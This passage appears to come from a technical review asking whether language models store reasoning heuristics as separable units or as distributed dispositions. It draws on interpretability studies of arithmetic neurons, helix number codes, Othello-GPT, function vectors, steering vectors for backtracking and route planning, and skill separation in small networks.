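The model's mistakes provide only weak evidence. In a sample of 50 solved and 50 failed problems, more heuristic neurons applied to the failed ones, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the right answer.

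Nikankin and colleagues traced how the rules develop by examining saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000. They found that the final set of heuristic neurons builds up gradually, rather than replacing an earlier method such as memorizing sums. At each stage, the neurons that would survive to the end accounted for 79 per cent, on average, of all the heuristic neurons' contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage.

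This gradual growth fits a collection of separate rules, but a single noisy procedure could also improve gradually. Pythia-6.9B is also poor at arithmetic. With numbers up to 300, it solves 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions. It solves 75 per cent of divisions, largely because half of the answers are 0. The experiments used only problems that the model solved, so they explain only its occasional successes.

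### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

If a model has stored a rule once, it should be able to use that rule in any format. In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues tested this in three Llama models, with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters, using arithmetic problems written in symbols, words and Python code. Accuracy varied widely with the format. Llama-3-8B solved 75 per cent of multiplications in symbols, 97 per cent in code and 65 per cent in word problems.

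They ranked the neurons for each format separately, selecting candidates by estimated effect and then patching them one at a time. The three sets of top neurons overlapped most when each contained about 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Larger sets overlapped less, which suggests that the formats share a core group of neurons and that the other neurons are more specific to one format.

In the keep-only test, Naganna and colleagues replaced the activations of all late feed-forward neurons except the shared ones with their averages. For addition and subtraction, keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to that of the full model. For multiplication and division, faithfulness rose more slowly as more neurons were kept. In the knockout test, removing only the shared neurons made faithfulness drop quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.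 Both tests left attention and the earlier layers intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only if the rest of the model supplies them with the right numbers.

The neurons also tend to keep the same type of rule. In Llama-3-8B, 31 per cent of the shared neurons received exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, averaged over the four operations. For addition the figure was 54 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when the labels were shuffled at random. But these types are broad, so a neuron that promotes results from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 300 to 330 in word problems would count as consistent, because both are result ranges.

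### Does the transfer carry a rule or an answer?

Naganna and colleagues looked for problems that a model solves in one format but not in another. For example, it might solve 68 + 95 in code but not in symbols. They then reran the model on the failed format, setting the shared neurons to the values they had during the successful run. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions with about 50 neurons per layer. It also corrected 80 to 85 per cent of failed multiplications, and about 90 per cent of failed divisions when the values came from word problems.

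They conclude that the model uses the same circuit for different formats, and that such failures come from different activity within it. The finding supports this conclusion but is weaker evidence about rules. In the successful run, the neurons were already responding to a sum of 163, and most of them promote particular results. In the classification for addition in symbols, nearly four fifths of the rule labels concern the result, and the rest concern the numbers being added. Copying the neurons' activity therefore puts much of the answer "163" into the failed run, which would repair it even if the model never applied an addition rule there.

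Transferring random neurons repaired almost nothing, so the choice of neurons matters. But random neurons would carry neither a rule nor an answer, so this control doesn't show which of the two the transfer supplied. Transferring values from a different problem would. If the transfer only switched on the ability to add, values from 21 + 34 should help the model solve 68 + 95, but if it carried an answer, the model should output 55. Naganna and colleagues describe a control with mismatched problems, but the text and captions of their paper report no result for it.

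A related experiment favours the second explanation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is six months after August?" and copied part of the residual stream at layer 18 into an unrelated addition prompt. The model then tended to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month. In more than 60 per cent of cases it gave the predicted sum or, less often, that sum plus 100. The transfer thus carried the earlier result into a prompt with different numbers. The experiment copied directions in the residual stream rather than the values of selected neurons, so the mismatched control is still worth reporting.

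### Many rules or one number code?

Another group of researchers describes the same neurons as parts of a single procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number $a$ approximately as

$$h(a) = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots\right]$$

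where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model and the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair works like a dial. On the dial with period 10, the number 68 points to 8, and 95 points to 5. Turning the dial from 8 by another 5 steps leaves it at 3, the last digit of 163. The dial with period 100 gives 63, and the plain term $a$ distinguishes 163 from 63. A line that winds around a circle is a helix, so they call this combination a generalised helix. The wave components are also known as Fourier features.

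To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for one number with its helix approximation. This restored most of the right answer's logit, giving 7.21 compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. GPT-J could still complete 80 per cent of the prompts when they kept just 1 per cent of its neurons (4,587) and set the rest to their average values. They modelled the input to each of these neurons as a sum of waves with the four periods plus a straight-line term. With the modelled inputs, the neurons achieved roughly 75 per cent of their normal performance.

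On this reading, a neuron for even numbers responds to the dial with period 2, one for last digits to the dial with period 10, and a range neuron to a slower wave or to the straight line. "The result lies between 150 and 180" would then describe how one neuron responds to a code that all of them share. Switching that neuron off would make the code less precise in that range, so accuracy could fall most on problems with results there, even if the model had no separate rule for them.

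Nikankin and colleagues argue that many heuristics build on Fourier features, along with other kinds of feature. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that turning dials may be one method among several. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the codes for two numbers into the code for their sum, and the helix for the sum explained Llama3.1-8B less well than it explained the other models.

Feucht and colleagues bring the two accounts closer together. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons, that add numbers both in ordinary sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons form separate clusters, each of which computes the sum as a wave with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10. For weekdays, the model adds as it would with ordinary numbers and converts the total into a weekday later, rather than using a cycle of seven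 at this stage. When the researchers set the waves to a chosen total, using directions found on ordinary sums, the model's answers about months and weekdays shifted accordingly. But they had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal, which suggests that the model also relies on other information.

In work published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, Anthropic researchers used circuit tracing and found something closer to an addition table in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method uses a helper network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers with a larger set of features, each active on few inputs. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59, and leads it towards an answer ending in 5. The same feature is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. For volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers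 count the years since 1959, the model predicts the year 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

A table entry that the model uses in so many contexts looks like a stored unit, but it could also be one value in a representation that many entries share. *Close enough?* (2026), a paper on errors in multiplication, lists further accounts, including one with separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. It also reports that models calculate more accurately when their representation of the output is closer to a clean wave. Nikankin and colleagues found that failed problems receive a weaker total contribution, which fits the shared-representation account as well as their own.

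Finding wave patterns in a model's representations of numbers can't settle the question, because *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows that language models with similar patterns can differ fundamentally in what those patterns let them distinguish. Testing rules that the helix can't express would be more informative. A code with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 doesn't naturally represent remainders on division by 7 or 11. Nikankin and colleagues left out divisors that no neuron matched, such as 12 and 14, but kept 7 and 11, which implies that some neurons did match remainders for those two. If switching off those neurons specifically impairs the model on problems with the matching remainder, the helix account is incomplete. If it doesn't, the matches may be chance results of a loose matching threshold.

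An experimenter could also remove only the neurons that promote results ending in 8. If the neurons carry separate rules, the model should still get results ending in 3 right, but if they set a shared dial, it should become less reliable on other last digits too. A few neurons that jointly set the dial would together be a stored unit for addition, but none of them alone would be a stored heuristic.

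### Narrow rules on the Othello board

Board games are a test case where experimenters know all the rules. Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves alone. Concurrent work cited by Nikankin and colleagues found that it does this with many heuristics. One neuron, for example, implements the rule that if a player has just moved to square A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to that player. The rule doesn't apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. It is also sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result.

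Othello has 1,036 arrangements of pieces that can make a move legal. Neurons in just three layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the move they support by 1.5 per cent on average, and changed the probability of other moves by 0.03 per cent. The effect is small but highly specific, as expected if each neuron carried its own rule and other neurons backed it up.

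Othello-GPT may be unusually suited to narrow rules. It is large for its task, so it has room for a separate rule for each part of the board. The obvious algorithm, which updates the board move by move, is also hard for a transformer to implement. The complete board state after a move only becomes available in the later layers, so the earlier layers can't use it to start calculating the next one. Researchers who examined the model couldn't rule out that it also has a compact algorithm alongside its rules.

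### Are heuristics all there is?

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an essay on LessWrong, extends the idea to neural networks in general. It defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" that a network learns from its training data. On this account, each layer contains several heuristics, later layers use their outputs, and the network generalises by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training.

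A reader objected that this explains nothing, because any computation breaks down into simple functions. Each logic gate in a computer is easy to understand, but a list of the gates doesn't explain what the computer is doing. The author concedes in the essay that a large enough bag of heuristics can account for any behaviour, and the essay's testable claim is that people will be able to understand the pieces. The reader proposed stricter conditions, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others, but the author preferred to wait for more experiments.

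Another reply cited simple ciphers in which each letter stands for the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Language models are unusually good at shifts of 13 places, which are common online, as we would expect if they used a bag of heuristics. They also do better at short shifts than familiarity alone would explain, which suggests they work through the alphabet step by step. The author answered that the same pattern would appear if the model had a rule for moving one letter forward and could chain it only a limited number of times. On that view, a step-by-step procedure also counts as a bag of heuristics.

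Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, provide evidence against the narrower claim that networks use only simple rules about the current situation. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose network is a transformer. The network represents good future moves, and in some positions these representations are crucial to the move it chooses. This result is compatible with the essay's hypothesis if look-ahead counts as a combination of heuristics. But by that definition, each step of the school method for addition is also a heuristic, even though the whole method solves every sum. The hypothesis therefore leaves open whether a network contains rules that work only on limited classes of problem, and whether anyone could remove one of those rules separately.

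### Scoring the arithmetic neurons

The evidence for stored units is stronger for the machinery of addition as a whole than for any single rule within it.

| Criterion | A single rule, such as "the result lies between 150 and 180" | The addition neurons as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | Partly: removal hurts the covered problems most, but others suffer too | Partly: separable from many other skills, less so from other arithmetic |
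| Reusable | Partly: neurons often keep their type of rule across formats | Yes: the same neurons serve symbols, words, code and dates |
| Addressable | Partly: swapping one last-digit feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku changes the last digit | Partly: strong steering sets the total but doesn't decide whether the model adds |
| Portable | Untested | Untested between models |

How separable arithmetic neurons are depends on which abilities an experimenter wants to spare. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing these neurons severely damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively unaffected. The operations within arithmetic are less clearly separated from one another. Nikankin and colleagues treat the four operations as separate circuits because the overlap between any two averages 54 per cent. This overlap is the number of neurons the two sets share, divided by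 the number that appear in at least one of them. At that level, two sets of 3,200 would share about 2,240 neurons, or 70 per cent of each set. Removing all the important neurons for addition would therefore also remove most of those for subtraction.

Steering and swapping features change the content of a calculation the model is already doing, but they don't make the model use a rule in place of another method. Copying activations from code to symbols doesn't test portability either, because it moves a temporary state within one model that already has all the weights.

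### How far arithmetic stands in for reasoning

These experiments use arithmetic partly for convenience. Each answer is a single token, and a neuron's fixed output vector can directly raise that token's probability. With a heuristic like "check a small case first", a neuron could at most make the opening words of the check more likely. The model would still have to choose the case, work it out and apply what it learned.

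Even the single-token results may not extend to every model. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the procedures people use depend on splitting numbers into digits, which is hard for a model that processes 226 as one token. A model with a token for each digit might therefore have learned a different method. Gemma-2-9B is one such model, and Kantamneni and Tegmark expect it to need extra steps to combine the digits.

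Mental arithmetic may also be closer to recall than most reasoning is, because experiments that sort weights by their curvature group it with memorized facts. In the citation example, the reasoning comes before the sum, when Claude 3.5 Haiku has to identify a journal's volume number and starting year as what determines the date, and select addition as the way to combine them. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers leave the question of how the model does this to future work. A heuristic such as "check a small case first" resembles this selection step more than it resembles the addition.

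## The case for stored units: directions that call up a reasoning step

Researchers who study reasoning steps such as "check a small case first" mostly look for directions in the residual stream rather than single neurons. If adding one direction makes a model take one kind of step, that suggests the model can call up that step separately from others.

### From a behaviour to a vector

A steering vector is usually the difference between two averages. Let $D_+$ be a collection of texts that show the behaviour, such as testing an idea on a small case, and $D_-$ a collection without it, or simply all the texts. If $a(p)$ is the activation at one layer for text $p$, the vector is

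$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p)$$

Whatever the two collections share, such as being in English, largely cancels out. On a new problem, steering changes the residual stream $h$ to

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha u$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive value should make the behaviour more frequent, and a negative value should make it rarer. The method can't separate the behaviour from anything that regularly accompanies it. If the texts with small cases are also mostly about geometry, the vector will partly represent geometry.

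### Function vectors and task vectors

Another method selects parts of the model instead of subtracting averages. It comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model should continue with "dirty". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether the model's activations represent the task itself, apart from the examples.

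They looked at attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each bring in information from earlier tokens. In GPT-J, they averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which show no consistent task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. If the right answer became more likely, that head carried information about the task. They picked the ten heads, out of 448, with the largest effects across all tasks. Adding up the average outputs $\bar{a}_j^{\,t}$ of this set of heads $A$ gives the function vector for task $t$:

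$$v_t = \sum_{j \in A} \bar{a}_j^{\,t}$$

Without any examples in the prompt, GPT-J solved 5.5 per cent of problems from six simple tasks, such as giving opposites or naming capitals. Adding the function vector raised this to 57.5 per cent, while adding the average of the whole residual stream raised it to only 9.5 per cent, so the choice of heads made a large difference. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures cover only problems that the model solves when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When a sentence prompted GPT-J to say what a word "usually means", the model gave an opposite 67.7 per cent of the time with the vector and almost never without it.

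Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently found much the same thing in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They took the activation vector at the arrow after the last word of a prompt with examples, and copied it into a prompt with only a new word and an arrow. The models kept 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they reach with examples, compared with 10 to 20 per cent without the copied vector. The vector could also override examples. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list but the vector came from a prompt that showed how to pick the first, the model picked the first item 78 per cent of the time.

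Some function vectors can be combined. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "capital of the first country in the list", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The resulting vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent when the prompt contained ten examples instead. The same method worked in only 7 per cent of cases when the task was to give the opposite of the last item.

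All of these tasks are short, and each vector came from a prompt that demonstrated the task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector forms as a weighted sum of the examples. If that is right, the vector summarises the prompt, and the ability to find opposites is somewhere else in the model. When a model uses a reasoning heuristic on its own, the prompt contains no demonstrations of it, so heuristics need separate experiments.

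### A nearest-neighbour rule in route planning

Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models*, came closest to finding a vector for a named heuristic. They studied how Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, handles the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A well-known heuristic is to always go to the nearest unvisited city. In one of their problems, this rule leads from city 0 to city 5, a distance of 37, and then to city 4, a further 26 away. The rule is quick and often gives a decent route, but it can leave a remote city until the end, when reaching it adds a lot of distance.

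They ran written solutions by Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained further in reasoning, through Phi-4. They recorded the activation at layer 17 for every token and grouped similar activations into 50 clusters. Then they read the tokens in each cluster to identify the reasoning step taking place there. One cluster was active where the solution picked the closest city, another just before it added up the length of a route, and another where it checked or compared results. For each cluster of interest, they averaged each attention head's output over the cluster's tokens and summed the averages for the 35 most influential heads, much as Todd and colleagues had done. They call the result a primitive vector.

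To test six of these vectors, they gave Phi-4 a problem and some random routes, and added one vector as the model continued. The table shows how three measures changed relative to the model's normal behaviour.

| Vector added to Phi-4 | Share of nearest-neighbour routes | Number of routes | Words about verifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | +56% | +72% | +104% |
| Generate a route | +5% | +144% | +25% |
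| Compute a distance | +22% | +37% | +199% |
| Give the final answer | +23% | +35% | +83% |
| Compare and verify, first cluster | +38% | +44% | +655% |
| Compare and verify, second cluster | +30% | +48% | +706% |

In every column, a vector with the matching role produced the largest increase, and the same was true of the three other measures that Lippl and colleagues used. The contrast between the first two rows is the best evidence that the nearest-neighbour vector has a specific effect. The vector for generating routes more than doubled the number of routes but hardly changed how many of them followed the rule.

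The vectors' effects overlap considerably, though. The nearest-neighbour vector also doubled the number of words about verifying, and the first verification vector raised the share of nearest-neighbour routes by 38 per cent. Each figure is also the best Lippl and colleagues found across six layers and all the positive strengths they tried. Picking the best of many noisy results makes almost any vector look effective, and the table includes no random vector for comparison.

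In the case the researchers describe, subtracting the distance vector had the opposite effect and made Phi-4 less likely to work out the length of a route. They tested adding two vectors together on smaller tasks, using one vector from naming the last node of a path and another from choosing the node with the higher reward. The sum made Llama-3-8B pick the better of two end nodes about as well as it does with examples in the prompt. The effect was weaker in Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning.

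Lippl and colleagues also took vectors for steps such as spatial reasoning and planning the final answer from Phi-4's activations on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Adding these vectors during route planning made Phi-4 produce more routes and a larger share of nearest-neighbour routes. They take this as a sign that the model reuses the same building blocks in both fields. But a competition problem about triangles doesn't involve choosing the nearest city, so a vector for planning the final answer can hardly contain the nearest-neighbour rule. It more likely shifts Phi-4 towards a careful style of working in which nearest-neighbour routes are common. Phi-4-Reasoning, which has that style, often starts with such a route. The transfer is therefore better evidence for a shared general tendency than for a portable heuristic.

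### Backtracking, doubt and examples in thinking models

Models trained further to reason at length, often called thinking models, show several habits more often than ordinary models do. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared five small models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 with five ordinary models. The thinking models wrote about twice as many sentences, and a larger share of their sentences expressed uncertainty, abandoned the current approach for another (backtracking), or made up an example to test an idea. Testing an idea on an example is the closest match in this research to the heuristic "check a small case first".

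For three of the thinking models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they collected solutions to 500 problems and had GPT-4o label each passage by the behaviour it showed. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over the labelled passages, including the token just before each one, and subtracted the overall average to get a vector. They then tested the vectors on 50 new problems. In all three models, adding a vector increased the matching behaviour and subtracting it reduced it. The vectors for most of the behaviours also pointed in clearly different directions.

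The experiment measured the share of tokens that showed the behaviour. A model that writes "let's try a simple example" more often may still choose useless examples, or use them when the method doesn't help. Adding a vector is also a large change, since the vectors were about as long as a typical activation at that layer. But subtracting a vector, which weakens that direction in the model's normal operation, made the behaviour rarer. A vector that only forced certain words into the output would not obviously have that effect.

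### A direction that the base model doesn't use

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether the direction for backtracking exists before a model learns to reason at length. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a thinking model made from it.

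Ward and colleagues gave both models the same solutions, which the thinking model had written. They computed one vector for each model from its layer 10 activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking passage, usually around the start of the previous sentence. They reasoned that activations from before the change of course are more likely to reflect its cause. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

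Adding the base model's vector to the thinking model increased backtracking about as much as adding the thinking model's own vector. Adding either vector to the base model produced no backtracking. The direction has a negligible direct effect on the probability of "wait", so it doesn't simply favour the words that Ward and colleagues counted as signs of backtracking. Vectors for other steps, such as deduction, had much weaker effects on the thinking model, but random noise made it write "wait" somewhat more often, which suggests that backtracking is easy to set off.

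Ward and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning gave an existing representation a new use. They suspect the direction represents something more abstract than backtracking, but they could not find a clear meaning. It is present in most of the text, including passages where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks where it is absent. They suggest the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They studied only this one pair of models.

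### Trigger or store?

These results raise an objection to treating the vectors as stored heuristics, which is that they may be triggers rather than stores. A trigger is a state that starts a behaviour, and a store is whatever in the model contains the means to carry it out. Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to references in a computer program. A program can call a sorting function by a short name, but the name contains no instructions for sorting. The name works whether those instructions are in one block or draw on code that many other functions share, so knowing that it works doesn't show how the instructions are stored.

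Their own results fit this comparison. Adding a function vector has a strong effect in a model's early and middle layers but very little in the late ones. If the vector already contained the answer, adding it late should have a strong effect too, so the later layers apparently compute the answer. Hendel and colleagues likewise say they have not explained how a model uses its task vector to calculate an answer.

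In the backtracking experiment, the base model has nearly the same direction as the thinking model but doesn't backtrack when an experimenter strengthens it. The difference between the two models must therefore be at least partly in the weights that respond to the direction. The experiment doesn't show whether those weights form a compact group or are spread throughout the network. A direction can control behavior without a stored rule behind it, as the aggression setting does in the badly tuned chess program.

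A defender of stored units can answer that a heuristic, like the rule for multiplying by 9, may have little of its own beyond the trigger. The nearest-neighbour rule combines looking up distances, finding the smallest and writing down the next city, and the heuristic might add only a vector that makes Phi-4 combine these steps. The defender can also point out that adding one vector mostly affects new routes while adding another mostly affects checking, which would be surprising if all reasoning behaviours came from the same undivided machinery.

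This answer is reasonable for the nearest-neighbour rule, because Phi-4 already uses the rule occasionally and so must have the abilities the rule requires. It works less well for backtracking, because the base model has the direction but doesn't backtrack, so training must have added something besides the trigger.

In either case, the vector is only an activation, so a lasting heuristic would have to be in the weights that produce the vector in the right circumstances, or in those that respond to it. Steering doesn't change those weights, but an experimenter could alter the 35 attention heads so that they can no longer write the nearest-neighbour direction. If Phi-4 then stopped producing nearest-neighbour routes but could still identify the closer of two cities, that would be good evidence for a stored unit.

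### Vectors that come and go

A later paper, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), examined when a model forms its task vectors. The team used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and prompts made of questions and answers marked "Q:" and "A:". They copied the activation at each marker token into a prompt without examples to see which activations would make the model perform the task.

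For most tasks, only activations at the colon just before the answer worked. Activations at the other markers had almost no effect, even though a simple classifier could identify the task from nearly any of them. The models thus encode the task throughout the text but form the representation that drives the answer only just before answering.

A single vector worked less well on tasks with more steps. When the prompt asked for several different operations in a row, the vector from the colon before the answer covered only the first. Representations for the later operations appeared at the commas between the answers, but copying the comma activations alone did not fully restore those operations. On two tasks that involved counting colours or fruits among three words, the vector recovered less than half the accuracy that the examples gave. Li and colleagues suggest that models spread their representation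 of such tasks over several tokens, and perhaps several layers. They note that their method would miss these representations because it copies one activation at one layer.

This is a reason for caution in reading the steering results on reasoning heuristics. Planning a route by the nearest-neighbour rule takes one decision per city. In their first experiment with Phi-4, Lippl and colleagues added the vector throughout the model's answer, so the model never had to form it again for the next city. The experiment shows what a constant signal can do, but it does not show whether Phi-4, when it follows the rule unaided, relies on one signal that returns at each city or on a different mixture each time.

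Sometimes a model contains a representation but makes little use of it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call such a representation inert in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They had Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models read long sequences of words that followed a path through a hidden grid. The models' activations came to mirror the grid, with neighbouring words close together. But when given a few examples of a rule such as "move two squares down", the models reached only about 40 per cent accuracy on a small grid and did worse on most other grids. Some of the models exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt stated each word's position, so the rule was not too hard for them. The base model's backtracking direction may be inert in a similar sense, at least for backtracking.

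### One concept, several vectors

If a vector belongs to a stored unit, the same vector should appear whenever the model uses that unit. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors still worked in GPT-J when they changed the labels and punctuation around the examples, though less reliably. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, varied the prompts more, using open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They tested seven relations, including opposites, causes and plurals, in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

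Function vectors for the same relation were almost unrelated between open and multiple-choice questions. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B had to respond to "salty" after a prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French. The opposites vector derived from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from multiple-choice questions mainly made the model write an opening bracket, as it would before the letter of an option. The one from French questions steered the model towards French opposites.

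Opiełka and colleagues then selected attention heads by a different criterion: their outputs had to be similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. Vectors built from these heads, using any of the three kinds of prompt, raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points. But they generally had weaker effects than function vectors on prompts in the original format. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two criteria had none of their top 20 heads in common. The heads that represent "opposite" most consistently are therefore largely different from those that contribute most to producing opposites. A model can contain an abstract representation of a rule and still rely mainly on format-specific signals to apply it.

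### How the vectors score

Whether these experiments support stored units depends on which counts as the unit, the vector or the weights that respond to it.

| Criterion | The vector that starts a behaviour | The weights that carry the behaviour out |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | Partly: subtracting it makes the behaviour rarer, with side effects that few experiments measure | Untested |
| Reusable | Partly: it works on new problems, but function vectors change with the format of the question | Untested |
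| Addressable | Yes: adding it makes the behaviour more frequent in several models | Partly: one vector sets them to work, but it also increases other behaviours |
| Portable | Partly: a base model's vector works in the thinking model made from it | Untested: copying a vector moves no weights |

The result is limited evidence for portability, because the criterion requires a transplant into a model that lacks the heuristic. The thinking model that received the base model's vector could already backtrack, and Phi-4 already used the nearest-neighbour rule occasionally. Ward and colleagues tried something close to such a transplant when they added the thinking model's vector to the base model, but the base model failed to backtrack. That failure is evidence against the vector being a complete, portable heuristic, though a group of weights could still meet the criterion. Success may also depend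 on when the vector is added, which researchers have since explored with hybrid models that combine steering vectors with a learned rule for when to use each one.

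## The case for distributed dispositions

Steering experiments can find a signal that starts a reasoning step, but they leave open how the weights that carry out the step are organised. The case for distributed dispositions begins with how training works. At each step, the training procedure measures how badly the model predicted some text and changes all the weights $\theta$ slightly to reduce this error, the loss $L$:

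$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the change. The loss depends only on the model's predictions. Suppose one set of weights keeps the rule for multiplying by 9 in ten neurons, while another spreads it over ten thousand. If both make the same predictions, they have the same loss, and the formula does not favour the ten-neuron version. Sharing neurons can even be an advantage, since superposition lets a model use fewer of them and most heuristics draw on abilities that other tasks also need. On this view, "multiply by 10 and subtract" can accurately describe what a model does even if no part of the model is devoted to that rule.

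The argument has a gap, because the formula doesn't favour mixing the rules together either. Only experiments can settle whether networks store their skills separately, and the clearest ones use small networks whose skills the researchers chose.

### Two unrelated skills in one network

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained networks on a puzzle that uses strings of zeros and ones. The first few digits act as switches, and each switch selects its own group of the remaining digits. The correct answer is 1 if the selected digits contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are three switches, and their groups contain 101, 111 and 100. If all three are on, the selected digits contain six ones, so the answer is 0.

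| Switches that are on | Selected digits | Number of ones | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 111 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 101 111 100 | 6 | 0 |

The last row is a composite task. A network could solve it by processing all nine digits at once. It could also solve the three simple tasks and combine their answers, since 0, 1 and 1 contain an even number of ones.

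Michaud and colleagues tested whether networks keep skills in separate places, using six switches and two families of tasks. One family contained the simple tasks for the first three switches and their composite, and the other contained the equivalent tasks for the last three. The two families share no digits, so if networks tended to separate skills, they should have done so easily here.

They then tried to remove the second composite skill while keeping the first. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much this changed the loss on the first composite task, and deleted neurons starting with the least important. Accuracy usually dropped quickly, so they trained the remaining neurons on the first composite task for 1,000 more steps. A network can't learn the task from scratch in so few steps, so any recovery must depend on what survived the deletion. Even when they deleted as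 many neurons as they could without losing the first skill, they could often recover part of the second. Some neurons mattered for most of the tasks in both families.

How entangled the two skills were depended on the network's random initial weights. In some networks, deleting neurons for the sake of the first skill permanently removed the second, while in others trained the same way on the same puzzle, much of the second skill could be recovered. If language models are similar, there may be no general answer to whether a given heuristic is a stored unit. Two models could follow the same heuristic equally well, but an experimenter might be able to remove it cleanly from only one of them.

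Further training can also pull the skills apart. Michaud and colleagues trained their networks for another 10,000 steps on the first composite task, adding a penalty to the loss:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains the weights into and out of one neuron. The penalty pulls a neuron's weights towards zero with the same force however small they are, so the weights of neurons that the first task doesn't need shrink towards zero. After this training, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons without harming the first skill, and they could not recover the second skill at any level of deletion. The first skill therefore fits into a compact part of a network, but the original network may not have had such a part. The extra training may have built it while erasing the second skill.

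### Skills that depend on other skills

Michaud and colleagues also studied how networks learn a composite skill. With four switches and four digits in each group, the composite task depends on 16 digits. Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one, 27 learned the composite task. Another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone, and none learned it within the same limit of 2 billion examples, even though all their examples were composite, compared with one in five in the mixture.

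One proposed explanation is that the first layer of the network works out the four simple answers and the second layer combines them. Networks with a single hidden layer, which can't combine results in this way, learned the composite task more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. But they still did better than networks trained on the composite task alone, so the simple tasks must also help in some other way.

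This result partly supports both views. Like the rule for multiplying by 9, a composite skill may have little machinery of its own, as the distributed view predicts. But if the explanation is right, the simpler skills are good candidates for stored units, since the network uses each of them both alone and within composite skills. Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and don't claim that everyday tasks depend on one another so strongly.

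### Deleting half of a language model's neurons

They also tried to narrow a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to predicting only Python code. They estimated how much each neuron and each dimension of the residual stream contributed to that task, deleted those with the lowest scores, and trained the rest on more code. For comparison, they deleted parts at random.

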